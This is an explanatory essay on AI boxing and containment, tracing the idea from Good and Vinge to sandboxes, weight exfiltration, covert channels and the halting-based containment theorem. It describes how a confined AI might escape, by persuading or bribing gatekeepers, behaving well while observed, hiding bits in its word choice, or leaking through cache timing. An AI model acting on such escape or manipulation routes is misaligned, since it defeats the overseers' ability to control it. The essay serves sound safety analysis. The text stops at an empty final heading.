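# AI boxing: can an AI be made safe by limiting it to text and denying it a body?

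## What an AI box is and where the idea came from

An AI box is a set of restrictions that lets an artificial intelligence system affect the world only through a few chosen channels. In the classic version, the system runs on one isolated computer, has no robot arms or other machinery, and exchanges typed messages with a small number of people. Writers also use the terms AI containment and AI confinement, which *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) treats as synonyms for AI boxing.

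The box is a precaution against a misaligned system, meaning one that pursues goals or uses means that its developers did not intend. A call-centre worker who gets a bonus for every closed ticket may similarly close tickets without solving anyone's problem. Boxing limits what the system can do in pursuit of its goals but does not correct them. The entry *AI Boxing* on the Alignment Forum, a website for researchers in the field, divides the problem into two questions: whether people can keep the system from interacting with the world, and whether they can keep it from convincing them to let it out. The second question concerns the gatekeeper, the person who talks to the boxed AI and has the power to release it.

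*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (Armstrong, 2013) describes a boxed system called an oracle, "a confined AI with no physical manipulators". People can interact with it only through text messages, and all it does is answer questions. Armstrong contrasts oracles with "genies", which try to carry out their owners' wishes, and "sovereigns", which pursue their own goals.

A boxed AI can still have a body, because boxing restricts the AI's effects on the world outside the box. Some theorists hold that intelligence requires a body, which would make a disembodied oracle impossible. Armstrong replies that an AI could have a body inside the box and still reach the outside only through questions and answers. The body could be a robot arm bolted to the floor of a sealed room, for example.

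### What a box can restrict

An actuator is a device through which a computer moves or changes physical things, such as the motor that opens a garage door. Removing actuators is the most literal part of boxing, and Armstrong describes an elaborate version. The machine sits in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, and has no manipulators and little or no control over anything with moving parts. Developers who are worried enough can bury it in a concrete bunker and surround the cage with explosives for a gatekeeper to set off. The restriction on moving parts is mainly meant to prevent manufacturing, since a system that can build things has many more ways to get out. Armstrong also prefers "dumb" barriers to clever ones, because an AI might hack an advanced electronic lock through its blinking light but could not break down a wall without limbs.

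Denying an AI a body is different from denying it network access, though discussions often conflate them. A computer with no motors but an ordinary internet connection can still have some physical effect by sending instructions to machines and people elsewhere. An air gap, the absence of any network connection between a computer and the outside, closes that route. For example, a laptop is air-gapped if it has no cable plugged in and its wireless card has been removed. Babcock and colleagues mainly consider laboratory tests, where physical disconnection is possible, but they still think it is insufficient because it does not protect the tests, the monitoring systems or the hardware itself from tampering by the AI being tested.

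A box may also restrict the system's answers. An output channel is any route by which information leaves a system. A car's dashboard has several, including the warning chime and the navigation screen. The chime has a much smaller bandwidth, meaning that it can carry far less information in a given time. If an oracle must choose each answer from N possibilities, one answer carries at most log₂ N bits. In Armstrong's strictest example, the oracle may reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", so each answer carries at most about 1.6 bits. A probability given to three figures has roughly a thousand possible values, or about 10 bits. A page of 2,000 typed characters, at 8 bits a character, can hold up to 16,000 bits, so the three-answer oracle would need around ten thousand replies to send as much as a single page. The restriction slows the release of information, possibly by a very long time,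 but it also makes the answers less useful, so the operators must ask more follow-up questions.

Limiting the size of an AI's answers does not restrict their content. Armstrong notes that an oracle limited in this way could still steer people in a particular direction with its answers. Developers can also restrict content, for example by accepting only legal moves from a chess program, but such limits are much harder to define for open-ended questions.

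Boxing assumes that the designers know which channels exist. They may miss a covert channel, one that carries information although nobody built it to, like a heating pipe on which prisoners tap messages. Babcock and colleagues mention that an AI might hide messages in ordinary output or, more exotically, reprogram non-radio components to work as radios.

In practice, a system can be under one of these restrictions without the others. An offline controller in a bottling plant has actuators but no network connection. A chatbot on a website has no motors of its own, but it is connected to a network and writes answers of almost any length. Whether either counts as "boxed" depends on which restriction the speaker means, and much of the disagreement about boxing starts with this ambiguity.

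### The sandbox and the serving system

News that a model has "escaped" often leaves unclear what it escaped from. Current systems have two quite different boundaries it could have crossed.

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment in which a model's commands and programs run. Web browsers use the same idea when they run a web page's code inside its tab and prevent it from reading the files on the visitor's disk. The serving system is the set of machines that hold the model's weights and run the model, and it is usually separate from the sandbox. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable equipment can run the model.

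Suppose a model is working on a programming task. The serving system computes text that includes a command. Another program picks out the command, runs it in the sandbox, and sends the result back as text for the model to process. This cycle may repeat hundreds of times. The weights stay on the serving system throughout, and the sandbox normally holds no copy of them.

If the model's commands break out of the sandbox, the model still runs where it ran before, but it may read files or attack computers that its developers meant to put off limits. The operator can stop new commands by shutting down the model on the serving system, although any program already planted elsewhere will keep running. If the weights leave the serving system, whoever holds the copy can run the model beyond the developer's reach, and shutting down the original does not affect the copy. Either failure can happen without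 the other. A human thief could copy the weights while the model sat idle, and a model could break into another company's network from its sandbox while its weights stayed in place.

This distinction mattered little in the older literature, which described a single machine that both held the AI and did its work, so one barrier around the machine would confine both.

### From Good to Vinge, 1965 to 1993

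The British mathematician I. J. Good supplied the premise in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned, such a machine could design better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion." The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, he wrote, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Vinge, 1993, *The Coming Technological Singularity*). Good relied on the machine's docility for safety and did not propose confining it.

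Later writers generally trace the idea of confining an AI to *Engines of Creation*, a 1986 book on nanotechnology by the American engineer K. Eric Drexler, though they usually use Vinge's wording. As Vinge reports it, Drexler accepted that superhuman intelligences were coming and that they posed a threat, but argued that people could embed them in rules or physical confinement so that their results "can be examined and used safely." Vinge called this Good's machine "with a dose of caution". Later authors treated rules and confinement as separate methods. In *Technological Singularity*, his revision of the essay for the magazine *Whole Earth Review*, Vinge (1993) cut the reference to rules from his summary of Drexler and kept only the confinement.

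*Engines of Creation* itself describes sealed containment in detail for replicators, molecular machines that copy themselves, rather than for AI. Drexler describes a laboratory the size of a thumb. Its working space is no wider than a human hair and sits inside concentric layers of sensors, diamond composite and a demolition charge, so that any attempt to open it destroys the contents. The laboratory lets information out but keeps replicators and dangerous tools in. After a public review, people could manufacture the resulting designs outside. Vinge attributes a very similar scheme for AI to Drexler, in which results come out for inspection while the AI stays inside.

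Drexler thinks simple replicators will be easy to contain because they will have no intelligence and nobody will design them to escape. That reasoning does not apply to advanced AI, for which he mostly proposes other safeguards in the same chapter, such as redundant parts, varied designs and AI systems that check one another. His book is credited with the idea of the box, but it also contains an early statement of the main worry about it, in an endnote to the chapter on machine intelligence. Drexler writes there that a machine able to pass for human in conversation would need a human capacity for scheming, and might use it to talk people into giving it more information and more power to act.

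Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, replied to Drexler at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored in March 1993. He argued that confinement is "intrinsically impractical" because a mind that thinks vastly faster than its keepers would find a way out. He was almost as sceptical of built-in rules, arguing that rules strict enough to be safe would leave a machine clearly less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals.

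### Mailing lists and academic papers, 2002 to 2017

For some years the argument took place mostly outside universities. Around 2002, people on internet mailing lists debated whether a careful gatekeeper could simply refuse to open the box. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky responded by playing the AI in role-played conversations.

Serious academic work on the idea began in 2010, when the philosopher David Chalmers discussed a "leakproof" singularity, in which developers would at first restrict AI systems to simulated worlds. *Leakproofing the singularity*, by the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2011), took up this idea, defined the "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem" and proposed a protocol for a more secure confinement environment. Yampolskiy claimed only that the protocol "might delay" harm from the AI while people benefited from its intelligence. Around the same time, Armstrong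 wrote a long study of oracles with Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom at Oxford, and the shorter paper quoted above draws on it.

Armstrong gave the field the useful term "capability control" for methods, such as boxing, that restrict what a system can do or find out. His term "motivational control" covers attempts to give the system safe goals, and a further group of methods aims to catch bad behaviour early. He thought that people already had a fair idea of how to do capability control and that further study would add little. He expected larger gains from work on motivation. He defended boxing as one precaution among several, but denied that a superintelligent AI could be considered safe merely because it was boxed.

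Drexler also came back to the subject in *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He explored strategies for safe access to superintelligent problem-solving, which is recognisably the aim Vinge had ascribed to him two decades earlier.

By 2017 the question looked more like one of ordinary computer security. Babcock and colleagues accepted Vinge's point about the long run and proposed containment for a narrower purpose, to test and develop systems whose safety would eventually depend on something else. One candidate was value learning, in which an AI learns what people value and furthers it. Another was corrigibility, which means designing an AI to help its makers find and fix its faults, or at least not to resist them. Developers would probably get neither right at the first attempt, so the container was meant to hold the early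 versions.

They also disagreed, in effect, with Armstrong's view that capability control was the well-understood part. They wrote that "essentially no work has been done" on stopping an AI from tampering with data or hacking its way to the internet. They examined the major products for sandboxing and for virtualization (running a simulated computer inside a real one), and found that every one had had critical vulnerabilities discovered within the previous two years. They proposed layering several dissimilar mechanisms and adding intrusion detection, so that a flaw in one mechanism would not compromise the whole system. This is much closer to what developers have to deal with now than the bunker and the explosives are.

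### From one sealed machine to a public service

Nearly all of these authors imagined a single machine in a single place. Vinge compared the AI to a person locked in a house, with limited data access to slower-thinking masters outside, and Armstrong imagined it in a cage. Drexler pictured advanced AI hardware as a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug. Its optical fibres carried as much data as a million television channels, some of it to systems that would build the machine's designs, so it was not an oracle. Babcock and colleagues left open whether a company or a university would build the first human-level system, but they were still mainly concerned with an AI under test in a laboratory.

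Developers instead built services. A company runs many copies of the same weights in large data centres, and very many people use them every day. The serving system cannot be fully air-gapped, because it has to receive requests and return answers. There is no single gatekeeper either. Armstrong imagined developers picking the least corruptible gatekeeper they could find, but nobody selects the readers of a public chatbot, and each reader decides alone what to do with the text. Many of the models also run commands, so part of their output goes to a computer before anyone reads it.

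Developers still use parts of the AI box, but they set the restrictions separately for each product and task. The same model may have its weights stored on closely guarded machines, run its commands in a sandbox with no network connection, and send its text to anyone with an account.

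## The arguments for and against relying on a text channel

Some arguments about a text-only box apply only to a superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than any human at almost everything. Others apply equally to today's chatbots and coding agents. An argument that is sound for one kind of system may fail for the other, so it matters which kind a writer has in mind.

### A system without hands

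The simplest argument for a box is that physical damage requires moving something, and a computer without actuators cannot move anything outside its own case. It cannot build a weapon or break down a door by itself. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong concludes that a well-designed physical box would leave an AI only one way out, which is to manipulate people into giving it access or help (social engineering). He considers closing off the other routes a real gain. Chalmers would also avoid robots at first, because a machine that shares people's surroundings may compete with them for space and energy, and can injure them directly.

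These premises hold however intelligent the system is, except that a computer's own processors might send out radio signals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom raises this possibility in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), according to a summary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. The conclusion, however, covers only what the system does by itself. A system limited to text could still cause harm through people who act on what it writes.

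Some writers argue more broadly that software without a body can do little harm at all. The economics blogger Noah Smith made this case about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023). He wrote that "all they do is talk," and only when someone tells them to. He listed ways humanity could die out quickly, such as nuclear war, engineered diseases and killer robots, and looked for a way a chatbot could cause each one. He argued that a chatbot could start a nuclear war only if an officer with launch codes asked its opinion and obeyed, and that robots did not act by reading text. Any correct instructions it gave for making a weapon would come from published sources, which a determined terrorist could find with a search engine. Chatbots might talk people into destroying themselves, but he thought that cults and despots already do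 that, and that the first few attempts would put everyone on guard.

In the disaster scenario he set out to rebut, which he attributes partly to Yudkowsky, humans carry out every physical step. AI systems steal millions from a bank, pose as a university or research consortium to order proteins from a laboratory, and pay someone to release the resulting bacterium.

Smith was writing about the chatbots of 2023, and he accepted that a more general AI might one day kill everyone. Several of his premises no longer hold. Developers now let models work for long periods without a prompt for each step, run commands on computers and control robots. Models can also do more than repeat what is already in print. His point about persuasion has held up better. If a stranger with money and a good story could get a laboratory to make a dangerous germ, the laboratory needs better checks whether or not the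 stranger is an AI. That is sound advice, but safety then depends mainly on checks wherever words can lead to actions, rather than on the box.

### Reading the answers first

A robot's movement has its effect at once, whereas a text answer does nothing until somebody acts on it. Before then, people can read the answer, test it, ask someone else or throw it away. If they can recognise a harmful answer and are willing to reject it, no harmful answer will be acted on. The argument depends on these two assumptions about the readers, but not on any assumption about how intelligent the system is.

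Armstrong suggests a way to check an oracle that gives far more answers than anyone can examine. The operators ask only questions that people could solve themselves, given enough time. Once the oracle has answered them all, the operators pick perhaps a thousand answers at random and check those thoroughly. They must pick afterwards, because an oracle that could predict which answers people would check might answer only those honestly. If all thousand are sound, the operators can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the answers are bad. (If 0.3% were bad, a random thousand would all be sound only about one time in twenty.) That is reassuring for an oracle that forecasts traffic, but 0.3% of 100,000 answers is still 300, and a single bad answer may be enough to cause a disaster.

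People cannot check the most useful answers in this way, because they consult a superior system about problems they cannot solve themselves. If it gives them a design for a new drug or a faster chip, they will want to make it, and the design can contain a harmful feature. Armstrong warns of brilliant technology with undetectable "poison pills". An oracle that can supply such designs does not need a robot arm to cause harm, because people will build and distribute its designs themselves.

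How risky it is to act on a boxed AI's answer depends on the question. Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 by hand takes a while, but anyone can multiply 89 by 97 to confirm them, and it makes no difference who proposed them or why. Computer-checked mathematical proofs work the same way on a larger scale. A drug is harder to check, because a trial can show that it cures the disease but miss an effect that takes ten years to appear. Likewise, a program may pass every test of the features its buyers wanted and still contain a hidden way in for an intruder.

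Undetectable poison pills probably require a superintelligence, or at least a system that knows the field better than its checkers do. A more ordinary version of the problem already exists, because programmers accept machine-written code they have not read closely, and a coding agent's commands often run before anyone reads them. Mistakes can get through this way as easily as deliberate traps. Limiting an AI to text works as a protection where people read the output before acting on it, but they often have good commercial reasons not to.

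### The prisoner and the gatekeeper

The text may also influence careful readers. In the classic argument, Vinge compares the AI to a person locked in a house, whose masters outside think a million times more slowly. Over some years of thinking, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free, and Vinge expected the same of a confined superintelligence.

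At that ratio, a year for the prisoner is about half a minute for the masters, and one of their eight-hour working days gives the prisoner about 900 years to prepare. The advice could be useful and still free the prisoner as a side effect, so the masters could not protect themselves just by rejecting bad advice. Vinge changed the phrase to "a way to escape" in the version for *Whole Earth Review*, which loses the idea that useful advice could also free the prisoner.

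The thought experiment gives the prisoner plenty of time but little new information. If a master takes one minute to reply, the prisoner waits nearly two years. In a week they can exchange hardly more messages than two people thinking at normal speed could. The prisoner can polish each message at length but has few chances to learn how people react. Vinge himself saw limits to speed alone. He doubted that a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight, and he thought a merely fast mind would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time. He expected minds that are better as well as faster to make a much more profound difference, though he found it hard to say what they would be like.

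Armstrong thinks that restricting what a boxed superintelligence can find out would gain its keepers little. It could infer a great deal from their questions, and they could not tell how much they had revealed. Chalmers argues similarly that a superintelligence with access to human writing could easily model much of human psychology. Present language models already have that access, because developers train them on vast amounts of human writing. However, Vinge's argument is about a superintelligence that thinks a million times faster than people, and present models do not think that fast.

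Another argument, which does not depend on speed, is that the gatekeeper is part of the security system, and people can change their minds, misjudge a stranger or take a bribe. The box is therefore no more secure than its gatekeeper's judgement. Reason's *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, quotes him as writing that "human beings are not secure systems."

Armstrong suggests that an advanced oracle might offer a world without poverty, hunger or disease, along with whatever the gatekeeper personally wants, so a kind gatekeeper would be no safer than a greedy one. The oracle might also exploit rivalries and weaknesses in the organisation that runs it. Since people can copy software and connect the copies, Armstrong pictures the oracle as a committee of extremely smart and convincing people who work together perfectly and very fast. Chalmers adds that it could point to the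 people who will die in the coming days unless someone lets it help.

Operators can make persuasion harder by having the AI talk only to people who have no power to release it, replacing those people every few hours, and requiring answers in a dry format that leaves little room for charm. But running the AI is only useful if someone with authority eventually learns what it produced, and the people who talk to the AI can pass a persuasive argument up to that person.

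No one knows whether any message could persuade a gatekeeper who is determined to refuse. People who claim that a superintelligence could always find one are extrapolating from human persuaders. Role-played escapes and trials of persuasive chatbots provide some evidence, but only about people and existing models.

Most current AI systems already have users and a network connection, so their release is seldom at stake. It matters more whether a model can talk its users into other things, such as a bad investment or a dangerous treatment, and that does not require superintelligence.

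### The comparison with chess

People who doubt that anyone could outwit a superintelligence often compare it to a chess engine. In the Elo rating system, each 400-point lead multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten. A casual player rated 1,100 is about 2,450 points behind the engine Stockfish 14, which has an estimated rating of 3,550, so the odds against the player are more than a million to one. The player can predict that the engine will win, but not which moves it will make. On this view, a keeper who blocks every escape route they can think of will likewise lose to an AI that finds another.

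Defenders of boxing reply that the comparison is misleading because humans write the rules. Stockfish wins from an equal position in a game whose rules neither side can change. Keepers can start the AI with only a king and three pawns, and an ordinary player with a full set of pieces should win from there. They can also do things that chess forbids, such as consulting other computers or switching off the opponent. If a large enough handicap can cancel out an advantage in skill, and a box is a very large handicap, superior intelligence alone does not determine who wins.

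That conclusion is right, but it leaves open how large the handicap must be. A player who starts without a knight would normally lose to an equally strong opponent. Yet a version of the chess engine Leela that its developers trained to play a knight down is an even match for human grandmasters. Chess players could discover this by playing many games. Nobody can work out how restrictive a superintelligence's box must be in the same way, because there is no superintelligence to practise against and people might not get a second chance after the first failure.

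Keepers also have less control over the rules than this reply suggests. The rules of chess are complete and public, but a keeper's rules depend on what the keeper knows about the hardware, software and staff. For example, security researchers have recovered a phone's encryption key by filming the power light on speakers plugged into the same USB hub, a method few people would have thought to forbid. The handicap also lasts only as long as the box does, and an AI that got out would regain most of the abilities the box had denied it.

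The argument from handicaps works better for present systems. Testers can measure what these systems do well and badly, and operators can add restrictions until they hold up in tests. The safety margin shrinks as models improve, so operators must keep measuring.

### An imperfect barrier

Armstrong argues that precautions can be useful even when they are imperfect, so he considers it too extreme to call a box pointless because a superintelligence will get out anyway. Car makers fit both seat belts and airbags for the same reason. When several precautions fail independently, their failure rates multiply, so three barriers that each stop nine attempts in ten would together let through one in a thousand. An imperfect box can therefore add protection, particularly alongside other measures. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021) tabulates Bostrom's list of such measures, which includes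 making the AI depend on rewards that people control, running it on inferior hardware or data, and setting tripwires that shut it down automatically if it becomes too dangerous.

Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom assessed many of these methods in their long study, *Thinking Inside the Box*. They thought developers should always use physical confinement, but that it would not be enough to make an oracle safe. They found the other methods insufficient, problematic or even dangerous, and warned against naively trusting a simulated world to hold the AI.

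They still saw reasons to prefer oracles. They argued that containing a system and getting accurate answers from it is strictly easier than making AI safe in general, and that operators have more ways to control a boxed system. They blamed much of the methods' weakness on a lack of research, and hoped that a few good ideas might improve them considerably. They thought even their negative results were of some use in guarding against false confidence.

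Using several barriers can create false confidence, because their failure rates multiply only if the failures are independent. If one gatekeeper controls the sensors, the tripwires and the wall, an AI that won over that person might get past all three. In the worst case, three barriers that share a weakness and each fail one time in ten would still let through one attempt in ten.

The risk of escape also grows with use. If each session with a powerful AI carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of escape, the chance of at least one escape in a thousand sessions is about 63%. Some proponents of boxing therefore want operators to run a very powerful AI only a limited number of times. Companies now try to serve as many requests as they can.

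Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, objects that where human survival is at stake, "there is no such thing as partial safety". He accepts that people can fully control something as simple as a fixed tic-tac-toe program, but he concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He reports general agreement that capability control is at best a temporary measure against such a system. This is a good reason to use other safeguards as well as boxing, but a poor reason to give up boxing, since cutting the chance of an irreversible disaster from one in ten to one in a hundred is worth doing.

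Bostrom similarly says in Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015) that denying an AI internet access or robot arms could be useful in the initial stages of development, but that nobody should expect to keep a superintelligent genie "locked up in its bottle forever, or even for a short time". The argument from layers is strongest at the early stage because if a fairly weak system escapes, its operators will probably be able to find the hole and repair it, whereas they might not get the chance with a superintelligence.

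### Agreeing on what counts as safe

Armstrong has another argument for oracles, which does not depend on the strength of the box. Anyone who builds an autonomous AI has to decide what goals to give it, and libertarians, communists, nationalists and religious groups would all decide differently. A safe oracle only has to stay in its box and answer questions accurately, and these groups could agree on that even if they never agreed on what a safe autonomous AI is.

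Armstrong estimates the difference with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing. The values of all these groups would take a very long program to describe, while the oracle's two requirements seem to need a much shorter one. By this measure, a safe autonomous AI is many orders of magnitude harder to build than a safe oracle, though he adds that readers can accept his general point without taking the measure too literally.

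The description may look short only because it uses everyday words whose full definitions are long. To follow a rule about staying in a box, a system must correctly understand where it is, what counts as the box and what its actions will cause. Armstrong himself considers defining space and time the biggest challenge for such rules. "Accurately" is not simple either. If someone asks how a city should reduce traffic deaths, an oracle could give a dozen true answers, and whether it mentioned speed limits or better buses first would please some voters and annoy others.

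People who agree on what an oracle is may still disagree about how to use it. Armstrong remarks that the difference between Hitler and Gandhi is irrelevant to whether an oracle is safe, but the two would ask it very different questions, and he accepts that owners could use an oracle in selfish or destructive ways. The same problem arises with systems much weaker than a superintelligence. Developers train current chatbots to refuse some requests, and when they decide which ones, they run into the disagreement about values that the oracle was supposed to avoid.

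### Usefulness against safety

A box could be perfectly secure if nothing ever came out of it, but Chalmers explained why such a box would be useless. Even if his "leakproof" simulated world kept an AI from acting on anything outside, people would have to observe the AI for it to be of any use or interest, and observing it would let out information that affects them.

Chalmers added that a superintelligence with some knowledge of its observers could get them to release it without addressing them, by behaving in the right way while they watched. To prevent this, its makers would have to stop information from getting in as well as out, and even remove quirks of the simulation that hinted at a designer. He thought this ideal was unattainable, and that a superintelligence that wanted to get out would almost certainly do so.

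Even so, he recommended building early AI systems in simulated worlds, which he considered almost certainly safer than giving them bodies. In one version, the AI's program runs outside the simulation, so the AI could search its entire world without finding the code it would need to rewrite to improve itself.

Chalmers's argument shows that a useful box must let some information out, but not that it must let out dangerous information. Designers can choose from a range of output channels. At one end, the system has no output and researchers learn from it by studying its internal workings, which would take far better tools than they have. Yes-or-no answers allow a little output, free text allows much more, and a robot body allows more still. Each step makes the system more useful and gives it more ways to affect the world. Nobody has found a channel that is both very safe and very useful for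 every purpose.

Designers can make a text channel safer for particular purposes by restricting what the AI can send. An AI that returns only formal proofs can be very valuable to mathematicians, and a simple program can check every line. Researchers have also designed oracles that choose their answers from a short list. But a customer who wants a working website will not be satisfied with yes-or-no answers, and would probably like the AI to put the site online as well. This trade-off between safety and usefulness applies fully to present systems, and much of the pressure on their developers is to widen the channel.

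### Dependence and competition

Even an oracle that never leaves its box and never lies could escape control in another sense, because people may come to depend on it. If its answers are good, companies, hospitals and governments will organise their work around them and find it harder to go without. Eventually nobody will dare to turn the system off, whatever it does, even though the off switch still works. Armstrong lists this possibility alongside persuasion and trickery. It requires neither a hostile goal nor superintelligence. Few governments would dare to shut down their electronic payment networks for a month, though these networks have almost no intelligence.

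The obvious remedy is to keep alternatives working. Hospitals practice using paper records in case their computers fail, and a company can buy from two AI suppliers. Both precautions cost money every year and look wasteful until there is an emergency. A second supplier helps less if its models share the first one's faults.

A box also restricts only the AI inside it. Other developers can build their own systems, and one who gives an AI a network connection and a bank account will often have a more useful product. Unless something stops all of them, someone will eventually run a dangerous system without a box. Vinge expected prohibition to fail for the same reason, arguing that the economic and military advantages of automation are so compelling that a ban "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Chalmers also thought that competition might lead developers to ignore safety constraints.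 Yet most of the early academic work on boxing focused on whether a box would hold, and barely covered what would happen elsewhere if it did.

One reply is that a box only has to work for a limited time. The first project with a powerful oracle might have several months before others caught up, and could use that time to find out how to make unconfined systems safe. But everyone else would have to trust that project with an enormous temporary advantage, and many people would reasonably refuse.

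Regulation is another way to deal with competitors. Governments impose strict safety rules on nuclear power plants and could impose containment rules on AI developers. Armstrong doubted that anyone could convince the world to back off from AI research, but containment rules would be less restrictive because they would govern only how a system is run. They would still have to bind developers in many countries and anyone who obtained a copy of a model's weights.

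## What has been proved about the limits of containment

In the early 1970s, computer scientists working on confining ordinary programs found that a program can leak information through almost anything it shares with other programs. A theorem published in 2021 shows that no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether running it will hurt people. The theorem does not prove that nobody could contain an advanced AI, although many readers took it that way.

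### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. For example, a company might run a supplier's payroll program and worry that it secretly sends the salaries to the supplier. Wrong payslips would reveal a miscalculation, but a leak usually leaves no trace. A confined program cannot pass information to anyone except the customer. Confinement does not require the program to keep working, so one that tries to leak may get stuck. An AI box poses much the same problem, with the AI as the program and its developers as the customer.

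Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious. The program can store the data and return it when its owner next runs the program, write the data to a file the owner can read, or send the owner a message. Other leaks misuse something meant for another purpose. The owner has to see the bill, for instance, so the program could encode data in the amount by charging $10.37 instead of $10.42.

A program can leak data even through files it only reads. Many systems prevent one program from writing to a file while another has it open. The confined program opens a file to send a 1 and leaves it closed to send a 0, and the owner's program reads the bit by trying to write to the file. With two more files to signal "sent" and "received", the programs can pass a stream of bits.

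The confined program can also send a signal by varying how heavily it uses the machine, which another program can detect as changes in its own speed. Lampson introduced the term "covert channel" for leaks like this one. Other activity on the machine adds noise to the signal, but as long as the effect is not exactly zero, a suitable code can still get a message through reliably. Sending it may take a very long time.

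Lampson's simplest remedy is total isolation, in which the confined program never calls on any other program. He considered this "quite impractical", because even reading a file involves the operating system. The alternative is a trustworthy operating system whose designers have listed and blocked every channel. Lampson thought this was possible, but doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. To block a covert channel, the customer decides in advance what it will show, and the operating system enforces that by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk activity. This can use a lot of computing resources, so Lampson also suggested accepting some leakage and limiting its rate. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner's 1975 reply similarly concluded that designers could close the other channels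 with little overhead, but that closing covert channels would slow the system unreasonably.

### Covert channels on shared hardware

Modern processors have made the problem harder, because they gain much of their speed by keeping traces of recent work. A cache, for example, is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. A spy program can fill the cache with its own data, wait while the confined program runs, and then measure how long it takes to read that data again. Slow reads show which parts of the cache the confined program has overwritten, so the confined program can send a message by choosing which parts to overwrite.

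In *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023) developed a way to prove that a defence against timing leaks works in seL4, a small operating-system core. Earlier researchers had proved that seL4 has no leaks through storage, but nobody had a similar proof for timing. The proposed defence gives each program its own part of the shared caches, resets the processor core whenever it switches programs, and makes every switch take the same time. Mainstream processors did not allow a complete reset, but engineers had added one to an experimental processor using 0.4% more chip area. This closed every timing channel of this kind that they knew of on that processor. Buckley and colleagues' method covers only a single processor core and excludes physical signals such as heat and sound, and they had not yet connected it fully to the existing seL4 proofs.

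These leaks still affect ordinary computers. The experiments in *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) used timing to identify several things a website's users and administrators were doing, despite the software barriers between the website and the observer.

An AI that writes text can also leak information through its choice of words. An agent that picks one of eight equally good summaries can send three bits without writing anything suspicious. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026) extends Lampson's question to AI agents that learn their behaviour. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system that runs such agents, lists ways they could leak information. The design cannot remove every covert channel, so it uses fixed templates, message sizes and sending times to slow the remaining ones.

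A covert channel of this kind also needs a receiver. In Lampson's example, the program's owner is outside and knows how the message is encoded. A boxed AI that varies its cache use communicates nothing unless a program or person outside measures the variation and can interpret it. Another copy of the same AI could do that, so a developer who runs many copies has more reason to worry about covert channels than one who runs a single isolated machine.

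### The halting problem

Even a box with no covert channels has an intended output, and someone has to decide whether that output is safe. The 2021 theorem is about this decision, and its proof depends on a much older result.

Some programs finish and others run forever. Running a program shows which kind it is only if it finishes, because a program still running after a year might stop the next day. The halting problem is to find a procedure that takes any program and any input and always determines correctly, in a finite time, whether the program will stop. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no such procedure exists.

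The proof assumes that a perfect halting-checker exists. A programmer could then use it to build a program called Contrary, which takes another program's code as input. Contrary uses the checker to find out whether that program would stop if given its own code. If the answer is yes, Contrary loops forever, and if the answer is no, it stops. When Contrary is given its own code, it therefore loops if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts that it will loop. The checker is wrong either way, so it cannot be perfect.

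### From halting to harm

*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, by Manuel Alfonseca and five colleagues, applies this result to dangerous AI. The paper describes a program R that receives data D about the state of the world. The function Harm(R, D) must return "true" if running R on D would harm humans and "false" otherwise. Like the halting-checker, it must always finish and give the correct answer. A second function, Control(R, D), then runs R only if Harm returns "false".

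To show that Harm cannot exist, the authors build a program called HaltHarm, which takes any program T and any input I. HaltHarm first runs T on I, sealed off so that this step cannot hurt anyone. It then runs an instruction called HarmHumans, which does hurt people. The proof takes four steps:

1. HaltHarm reaches its harmful instruction only if T finishes.
2. HaltHarm therefore harms people if T stops on I, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
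3. A perfect harm-checker would have to work out which of these will happen, and its answer would reveal whether T stops.
4. This would work for every T and every I, so the harm-checker would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program only a few lines long whose safety is hard to judge. The program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and does something forbidden if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have not proved or disproved since the eighteenth century, is that no such number exists. Anyone who could certify that the program is safe would therefore have proved the conjecture.

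Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from programs to AI by assuming that a superintelligence could simulate any program, that its input could include any program's input, and that it has at least one harmful instruction available. They conclude that no single algorithm can contain it in every case. The Max Planck Society, where two of them worked, headlined its press release *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*.

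The proof does not depend on intelligence, however. A beginner could write HaltHarm, and the same reasoning shows that no procedure can check every possible phone app. The authors accept that people sensibly use phones anyway, but doubt that the same practical confidence would extend to a superintelligence. The theorem already applies to anyone who wants to check all the programs that today's coding agents might write. Alfonseca was therefore too modest in saying that it will be "just a theoretical exercise" if nobody ever builds even human-level AI, as Yuan (2021) reported for the news site Synced.

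The result also depends heavily on its definition of "containable", which requires a strategy that stops the machine when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. A box that let nothing out would harm nobody, but it would fail this definition because it would also block everything harmless. The theorem therefore shows that no gatekeeper can let out everything harmless and nothing harmful, but it doesn't show that a sealed box must leak.

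### A checker that refuses doubtful cases

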